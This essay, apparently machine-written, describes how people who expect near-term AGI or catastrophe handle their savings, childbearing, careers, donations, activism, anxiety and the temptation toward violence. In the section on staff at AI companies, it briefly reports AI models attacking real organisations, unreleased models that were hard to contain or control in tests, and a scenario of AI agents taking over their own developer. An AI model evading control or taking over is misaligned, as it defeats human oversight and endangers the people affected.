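Two people with the same 50% p(doom) should make opposite choices here, because they expect different futures if humanity survives. Someone with a p(doom) of 80% has more reason to save than an optimist who is nearly certain of abundance. The 80% case depends on the guess that lost wages would make a dollar more valuable. If a dollar were worth no more than usual in that future, its average value would fall to $0.86, and the person should spend it.

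A dollar saved at 5% grows to about $4.32 over 30 years, so saving it beats spending it if the chance of living to need it is above about 23% (1 divided by 4.32). That threshold is lower for people who would otherwise have almost no income in old age, and higher for people who care much more about the present.

Saving needlessly is also an easier mistake to live with than failing to save. Gizmodo argues against Musk that if he is right, people who saved will have everything they need anyway, and if he is wrong, people who listened to him will be in trouble. This is mostly right, but it understates how much someone who really does have only a few years left would lose by saving, since they couldn't later take a trip they had given up.

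Pausing saving for a short time is a fairly cheap compromise. Someone who plans to save the same amount every year for 30 years at 5% but skips the first three years ends up with 18% less, and can make up the loss by saving 22% more in each remaining year. If they skip the first ten, they lose half the total and would have to double their later contributions. Emptying a pension or running up debt is much harder to undo, especially for older people.

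Employer matching can give even someone who expects to be dead by 2035 a selfish reason to contribute to a retirement plan, up to the limit of the match, if the plan's rules aren't too strict. Many US employers add money when their staff contribute, in some cases a dollar for every dollar up to a limit. A full match raises the worst figure in the extinction table from $0.54 to $1.08. Savers may also be able to withdraw the money before retirement. They usually owe a 10% penalty on top of income tax, but $2 still leaves $1.80 after the penalty and before the tax. They may have to leave the job first, and some employers take back their share from people who leave within a few years.

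### Shares in AI companies

Some believers would rather change what they invest in than how much they save. AI shares could protect against lost wages because they might rise in value as wages fall. They would be useless after human extinction and probably not much use in a world of abundance. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote "Situational Awareness", started an investment fund based on his view of AI. But a fund manager earns fees on other people's money, so his position is not quite the same as that of someone investing their own pension.

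An investor can be right about a technology and still lose a lot of money. The internet changed daily life about as much as its enthusiasts hoped in 1999, but the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell 78% between 2000 and 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Share prices may already include much of the growth that believers expect, because other investors can also see METR's charts. The gains could also go to a company that doesn't exist yet, or to customers through lower prices.

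The case for owning AI shares as protection is weakest for people who work at AI companies. Their pay, and often part of their wealth, already depends on the industry, so they could lose their job and their savings together if AI progress stalled. An engineer at one of these companies who wants protection should probably own fewer AI shares than a translator or an accountant.

Fear of falling behind seems to influence some researchers at leading AI companies. Qureshi describes a writer who interviews such researchers at length and off the record. Their motives include fear of a permanent underclass, real optimism, and the belief that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. Interviews like these can't show how common each motive is.

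### Children and relationships

The evidence about family decisions is almost entirely anonymous. One forum user put plans for a second child on hold in 2020, when they began to expect AI much sooner. Both parents had wanted the child, and the user wrote unhappily that they could have had one by then. The user also spent two-thirds of their time working in San Francisco, away from their family in Boston, and said they would not have done so if they still expected AI to take 30 years.

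Research on climate change suggests that doubts about having children could be common among people who worry about the future. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 39% said that climate change made them hesitate to have children. Those who hesitate may still decide to have children, and many of them were too young to be making the choice.

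Believers may delay having children because they don't want a child to have a short or frightening life, or because they want to keep their time free for AI safety work during what they see as the decisive years. Those in the second group may intend to have children later, but fertility declines with age, particularly after the mid-thirties, and a couple who wait five years may find that they can no longer conceive. A five-year pause in pension contributions is easier to reverse, because people can catch up by saving more.

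The probability of extinction doesn't settle whether to have children, just as it doesn't settle whether to save for a pension. Even at the 25% risk that the median respondent gave in the February 2026 survey on existential risk, a child born today is much more likely than not to grow up. For someone who expects extinction within a decade, the choice depends on whether they think a short, happy life is worth starting.

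The belief can strain or improve relationships. One forum writer compared their new timelines to a medical diagnosis that everyone shares but hardly anyone will take seriously. Holding this belief would be lonely in a marriage where the other partner didn't share it, especially since couples usually make decisions about pensions and children together. Other people wrote that they had begun to hold more parties with people they loved, or planned to visit places they had always wanted to see, though they might have been glad to do these things anyway.

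### Shelters, stockpiles and ordinary life

The best-known case of someone planning a shelter is that of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2023 he spoke of building a bunker before the company released AGI, according to reporting by the journalist Karen Hao (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). A researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture". Sutskever reportedly wanted the bunker to protect OpenAI's scientists from governments that might try to seize the technology. There is no public sign that OpenAI built it.

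A bunker would be little use against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it could help in a war, a plague or a long power cut, any of which AI might make more likely. Keeping a few days' food and water at home is sensible even for people who don't believe in the singularity, because it would help in a storm too. There is little evidence that believers do much more than this.

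Many people seem to change nothing about their lives. One forum user, a university teacher in Sweden, thought AI or something else was quite likely to threaten humanity soon. Their parents owned four houses in a forest, which might be a good place to survive, but the user had made no special preparations. They loved their job and their family, and couldn't think of anything they still needed to do before they died.

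Critics such as Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged believers to put money behind their views, and some people treat an ordinary life as a sign that the belief is insincere. The retirement calculation shows why this is a weak test. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% can have good financial reasons to keep paying into a pension and good personal reasons to keep a job and a home they like. The test works better against people who say they will almost certainly die within a few years but still give up pleasures now for the sake of their old age.

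### Anxiety, sleep and a sense of purpose

Many people outside rationalist communities also worry about AI. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) found that 53% of the 2,201 US adults surveyed in April were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. That increase is well above the two-point margin of error. But the question covered every new technology and every kind of harm, and more people (62%) were anxious about paying their bills.

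The one survey that set out to measure existential anxiety about AI is much less reliable. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, recruited 300 people in Saudi Arabia through social media and concluded that 96% of them had a fear of death connected with AI. They added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each statement in an existing questionnaire about death, guilt and meaning. Nearly half the participants had not heard of tools like ChatGPT. About 82% apparently disagreed with the statement "I know life has meaning", which is so implausible that either many of them must have misread it or someone recorded the answers backwards. The survey also had no comparison group that answered the statements without the mention of AI.

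Therapists report seeing more of this anxiety. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who told *The New York Times* that fears about AI now came up regularly in her work, even with clients outside the technology industry. She said she had never seen "an existential threat like this". Her experience is useful as an early sign, but therapists see only people who have sought help, and few places are as preoccupied with AI as Silicon Valley.

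The psychiatrist Jo (2026) reviewed the research in *Artificial intelligence anxiety* and sorted AI anxiety into five overlapping kinds. Four concern keeping up with the technology, losing work, losing control to systems that nobody can explain, and the blurring line between people and machines. The fifth, fear of catastrophe, is closest to the fears in this community. Jo regards AI anxiety as a reaction to stress that can make existing problems worse, rather than as a separate mental disorder. The evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms is still limited.

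Forum posts describe the fear of catastrophe in more detail, but they don't show how common it is. Several people described months of distress after they came to expect advanced AI sooner. One person's insomnia got worse. Another wrote that it was like a terminal diagnosis that also left them isolated. That person sought counselling and found that antidepressants helped. Some lost motivation because nothing they could do seemed likely to work. A few wrote that the worst had passed and that they now felt only occasional flashes of dread, but at least one was still miserable. People who were doing very badly may not have posted.

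The belief doesn't make everyone unhappy. One forum user had become much less worried about climate change, partly because they expected fusion power to arrive sooner. Another barely reacted to shorter AI timelines because they had always been more afraid of frailty, dementia and poverty in old age than of dying.

Other people find purpose in trying to prevent the disaster. Soares mentioned a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis, who thought that people facing the threat of an atomic bomb should keep doing ordinary human things such as playing tennis. Soares would rather they lobbied for treaties. He also told the podcast that he doesn't think catastrophe is inevitable, which may make his belief easier to live with than one would expect from the probability alone.

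### What is known to help

Jo found few studies that test treatments for AI anxiety, so most of the advice comes from research on other kinds of anxiety. Cognitive behavioural therapy is a common choice. The therapist helps the patient notice an automatic thought, examine the evidence for it and find a more balanced one. Jo's example is a patient who thinks AI will completely replace their job and learns to see that it may automate some tasks but their judgement will still matter.

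Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) often corrects exaggerated estimates of danger. This is harder with someone who fears extinction from AI, because specialists disagree so widely about the risk that a therapist can't say which estimates are exaggerated. A patient who has read more about AI than the therapist may also win the argument. The therapist can still work on thinking that is clearly distorted, such as treating a 20% risk as a certainty, and on habits that do harm whatever the true risk is. For lasting insomnia, the standard first treatment is a form of CBT designed for sleep, which doesn't require the patient and therapist to agree about AI.

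Acceptance and commitment therapy, or ACT, avoids much of the problem because it doesn't depend on showing that the fear is mistaken. Patients practise noticing that a frightening thought is a thought, for example by changing "We are all going to die" to "I am having the thought that we are all going to die", which puts a little distance between them and the fear. They then choose actions that fit their values, even while still anxious. The American Psychological Association's *Struggling with your career?* (2026) reports that an ACT-based programme was linked to better well-being and less distress among people with difficulties at work. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to people who expect everyone to die, which is a much bigger problem than trouble at work.

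Jo also recommends meaning-centred therapy, which helps people find value in relationships, attitudes and responsibilities as well as careers. Psychiatrists developed it for people with advanced cancer, so for someone who feels they have little time left, it may be more suitable than treatments designed for unrealistic fears.

Some of Jo's practical advice costs nothing, such as choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent checking them and avoiding AI news before bed. Repeated checking can make anxiety worse, even though it may feel like a way to reduce uncertainty. This seems particularly relevant to people who follow every new model release, because almost no one needs to read a forecast the night it comes out. Exercise, time outdoors and time with other people can also help.

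Jo's suggestion that patients learn more about how AI works may not help some LessWrong readers. Studies have found that people who understand AI better tend to be less anxious about it, and a lesson in what chatbots can't do might reassure someone whose fear comes from headlines. But LessWrong readers already know far more about AI than most of the public, and reading more may be contributing to some of their anxiety.

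Talking to people matters too, but it can be hard to find a listener who neither dismisses the fear nor fully shares it. In *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (December 2026), Ramaiz announced free online classes for licensed therapists, starting in January, and a public directory of those who complete them. Ramaiz, a clinician, says people in AI often spend their first few sessions explaining their work. Two classes might save clients that time, though they won't make a therapist an expert.

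Chatbots are easier to reach than therapists, and 17% of the adults in the American Psychiatric Association's poll had discussed their mental health with one. Jo accepts that chatbots can give temporary comfort but warns that some vulnerable people may start using them instead of friends or professional care. Anxiety about AI deserves professional attention when it keeps disrupting sleep or work, or when someone starts withdrawing from others. Thoughts of suicide need immediate help from a crisis line or the emergency services, whatever the person believes about the future.

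## Effects on careers, donations and activism

People who expect AI companies to automate their own research within two years have little reason to pursue plans that take ten years to produce results, and this explains much of what believers do with their careers and donations. But people who agree about when this will happen and how dangerous it is still make opposite choices, such as joining an AI company or campaigning to shut it down.

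### A doctorate or a job

Suppose a doctorate takes five years and doubles the value of a person's later work on AI safety. Suppose also that such work stops mattering at some deadline, because either AI has taken over the research or disaster has struck. The table counts a year of work without a doctorate as 1 and a year of study as 0.

| Years until the deadline | Job now | Doctorate first |
|---|---|---|
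| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 |

Taking the job makes sense for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, but studying makes more sense for someone who expects AGI in the late 2050s, as the LEAP panel's answers imply.

Uncertainty about the deadline favours the doctorate. A person who gives even odds to a deadline in 3 years and one in 20 should expect 11.5 years' worth of work from the job and 15 from the doctorate, despite a 50% chance that the doctorate will be useless, because the later deadline leaves many more years to work. The job would be the better choice only if a year's work before the early deadline were worth more than 3.3 times as much as a year's work before the late one.

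One more person working on AI safety could make a large difference now, because so few people do. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that about 1,100 people worked on it full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. If the field kept growing by 40% a year for another decade, it would have more than 30,000 people, and one more would make much less difference. McAleese's figures don't show how many of the newcomers gave up a degree to join.

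Doctoral students do research while they study, and can leave early if they come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. The MATS training programme is a quicker way into AI safety research and takes about three months. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI, partly because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030.

### Giving now or later

Donors can make a similar calculation about when to give. Money invested at 5% a year after inflation grows by 63% in ten years, so a donor who waits that long can give more, but the gift is wasted if it comes too late. Giving now is therefore better if the chance of being too late is above 39%. In the February 2026 survey on existential risk, 73% of respondents thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2035, so giving now is better for them if they treat AGI as the deadline. The LEAP panel's answers imply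 only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is a reason to invest.

Waiting also gives donors time to learn which projects work. But AI safety groups may soon receive much more money from other donors. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has now gone public. If that money is coming, a small grant that lets a group hire people this year could do more good than a larger grant later.

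MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025. It sought $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from a matching grant (MIRI, 2025). It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the whole match. The shortfall is poor evidence of how soon donors expect advanced AI, because MIRI had changed its work since many of them last gave and didn't know how many would support the new programme.

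MIRI doesn't claim to know when AI might end the world. It aims to keep two years' spending in reserve, which is more than it would need if it were certain that only a year remained.

### MIRI's turn from research to advocacy

For about two decades MIRI worked mainly on the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence. In December 2020 its president, Nate Soares, wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research.

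MIRI's leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before companies built AI smarter than people. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and the public had also been more receptive to concerns about AI than they expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week.

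In autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, which wasn't especially soon. They changed course because they expected a solution to take longer than that. Even someone with fairly long timelines could reach the same conclusion if they were pessimistic enough about the research.

MIRI thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of. One colleague dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research and that governments needed technical work on safety standards more than philosophical arguments. An outside critic feared that MIRI would fail in politics and also put people off technical research.

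By the end of 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and had spent about $7.1 million that year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and its chief executive had testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee. MIRI also reports that members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, though all this attention falls far short of a treaty.

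Treaties are often slow, so campaigning isn't obviously the better choice for someone who expects the singularity soon. In 1955, governments began the talks that led to the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. But once the leaders wanted a deal, the final negotiations took less than two weeks. If AI negotiations followed the same pattern, perhaps after a frightening accident, having a draft treaty ready would help.

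### Joining, staying and resigning

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff did not understand what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

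eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* explains that Coxon worried competition could later push even a careful company to accept greater risks. He did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners on safety now. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though it isn't evidence that he is right. His post had more than 115 million views within days.

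Two Anthropic colleagues publicly agreed with much of it but stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

People who take safety jobs at AI companies usually argue that someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, so it should be someone careful. Safety researchers also need access to the newest models, which outsiders may not see for months. If a worried researcher leaves, the company may hire someone less worried.

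This reasoning causes trouble when rival companies all follow it. Suppose each of two companies puts the risk of disaster at 20% if it builds superintelligence first, 30% if its rival does and 5% if both wait. If neither trusts the other to wait, both race to avoid the 30% risk, and the risk stays far above 5%. Each also believes it is the more careful company, and they can't both be right. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks, graded AI companies in summer 2026. eWeek notes that Anthropic got the best overall mark, a C+, but that both it and OpenAI got a D+ on existential safety.

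Safety-minded staff can also speed up AI development. Before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Paul Christiano helped develop the training method that made ChatGPT possible. Safety teams don't always have lasting influence, either. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

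When a researcher resigns, the race loses one skilled person and the public learns something about the company. The usual objection is that a big company can replace almost anyone within weeks, while the person who left loses any say in what it does. Coxon's case partly answers this, because he got far more attention by leaving than he could have by staying. The next researcher to resign will probably get less. There is also no good way to tell whether his resignation changed company policy, since AI models' attacks on real organisations were pressuring the companies at the same time.

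Staff can also act together without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A large group is much harder for a company to replace than a single researcher. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up equity, and the signatories did not threaten to stop work.

By November the disagreement inside the companies had sharpened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training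 new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Almost all the sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the account fits what Hubinger and Marks have said under their own names.

Staff also discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use. This would keep the models from criminals but do little to prevent the scenario that worries Christiano, in which AI agents first take over the company that built them. The company could also keep using those models to build stronger ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

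### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

The best-known AI protest groups are PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Its volunteers lobby politicians and hold lawful demonstrations. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its members use non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

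Both groups are small compared with the number of people who tell pollsters that AI worries them. PauseAI's June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind's London office drew about 60 people. PauseAI also organised an open letter that probably mattered more than the size of the crowd. Sixty British politicians signed it that summer, accusing Google of breaking a safety commitment.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop trying to build AGI. He fasted for about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, and Sheremet stopped after about two weeks. The strikes attracted international press coverage, but neither company met the strikers' demands.

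The London strikers demanded only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. That condition answers the main objection to a pause, that it only helps less careful rivals. A pause would still need a way to check that everyone had stopped, and it would have to cover companies in China as well as the United States.

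Hunger strikes can show how strongly someone holds a belief, but they are risky for the strikers and a company can wait them out. Letters to politicians are less dramatic but seem a better use of time for most people, particularly those who expect to have several years before a singularity.

### Violence

Six deaths linked to the Zizians are the most serious violence connected with the rationalist community. They occurred in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont between 2022 and 2025. The victims were a landlord, a US Border Patrol agent, the parents of one of the group's associates, and two associates who were killed in confrontations. In 2025 prosecutors charged one person with murdering the landlord and another with murdering the agent. By late that year they had charged nobody with killing the parents.

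The motives are not well established, and fear of AI explains little of what is known. The landlord had a long rent dispute with his tenants and was due to testify against some of them. Neither he, the couple nor the agent had any role in AI. The group had adopted ideas about AI and decision theory, but also militant veganism and an unusual theory of the brain. It had fallen out with the wider community years earlier, and in 2019 police arrested four people from the group at a protest against a rationalist event.

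An attack on 10 April 2026 had a much clearer connection to AI. Early that morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying the names and addresses of AI executives.

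Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and other state charges, which carry sentences of 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The US Department of Justice (2026) also brought two federal charges, one over explosives, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and one over an unregistered firearm, with a maximum of 10 years. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

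Court filings describe writings in which Moreno-Gama called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". KRDO, a Colorado television station, reports that he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, a reference to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports his lawyer's statement that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. Both accounts could be true, because a delusional person can choose a target based on ideas that thousands of others hold peacefully.

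PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though a moderator had flagged one as ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). The head of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026).

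San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). People who sincerely expect extinction can hardly avoid alarming language, and they would be wrong to hide a danger they believe in. But they can avoid calling particular executives murderers, and they can accompany their warnings with a statement that violence would be wrong.

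In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone associated with Stop AI. The group had lost contact with a member and feared he might endanger himself or others. It warned the AI companies' security staff and the public, though it knew of no specific threat.

These cases are weak evidence about most believers. Tens of thousands of people read LessWrong and similar sites, and a handful of them have committed or planned violence. With so few cases, it is almost impossible to tell whether believers are more violent than other people of the same age, or whether the violent ones would have turned to violence over another cause. An overwhelmingly peaceful community may still need to watch for people in crisis.

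### Why high stakes don't excuse breaking moral rules

A person who thinks AI will kill eight billion people might conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Yudkowsky argued against this kind of reasoning in 2008, in LessWrong essays that many members have read. In his view, people evolved to seize power and harm rivals while sincerely believing they were acting for the good of the group. Someone who finds a convincing argument for doing something terrible should therefore suspect the argument, because they could be deceiving themselves without noticing.

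Suppose 1,000 people consider an extreme act that would do great harm, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified. The chance that at least one of them does it is 63%. Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The remedy is for each person to follow a rule that the others would also accept, even when their own calculation supports a different choice.

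Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and had said he would take big gambles to do more good. After FTX collapsed, a jury convicted him in 2023 of stealing billions of dollars from customers. William MacAskill, who had helped to inspire Bankman-Fried's giving, repeated that people should not do serious harm for the sake of a greater good. The causes that the fraud was supposed to help also lost a great deal of money and trust.

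Violence would probably also fail in practice. AI companies employ thousands of people in several countries, so one attack would delay their work very little. It would make the companies more secretive and give politicians a reason to ignore peaceful campaigners. A treaty also requires rivals to trust one another, which is harder if its supporters are attacking the people who would have to sign it.

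Critics reply that Yudkowsky doesn't oppose all force. In his *Time* article he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a moratorium. His defenders point out that, unlike a person with a petrol bomb, a state enforcing a treaty acts under public rules, gives warning, and answers to other states. The distinction is sound, and most people accept it for police and armies. But an airstrike on a nuclear power could start a war, so anyone who supports the policy has to weigh that risk too.

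### The cost of being wrong about a career

Someone who prepares for a near date that doesn't come may be left at 35 without a degree, with small savings and experience that few other employers want. Someone who prepares for a distant date may still be studying when the most important decisions are made. In the doctorate example, taking the job loses a third of the possible value if the deadline turns out to be 20 years away, while studying loses all of it if the deadline is three years away.

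The person could also work for two years and start a doctorate only if the deadline still looks distant. If it is 20 years away, they get 28 instead of 30. If it is three years away, they keep working and get 3. At even odds, that averages 15.5, which is better than either original plan. This plan depends on knowing more in two years than they do now, which seems likely, since the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 will have come true or failed by then.

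Some jobs also leave people with more options than others. Skills in computer security, machine learning engineering and government policy are useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2058. Experience recruiting people into AI safety is harder to use elsewhere. Universities will often hold a student's place for a year, but a criminal record from a sit-in can affect visas and jobs for much longer.

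A mistake about AI risk can harm people other than the one who makes it. An engineer who joins an AI company and is wrong about its safety may help cause a disaster, and a campaigner who wins a long pause and is wrong about the danger may delay treatments that would have saved lives. Neither can know in advance whether they are wrong, but the engineer can at least decide before starting what would make them leave, and tell a friend outside the company.
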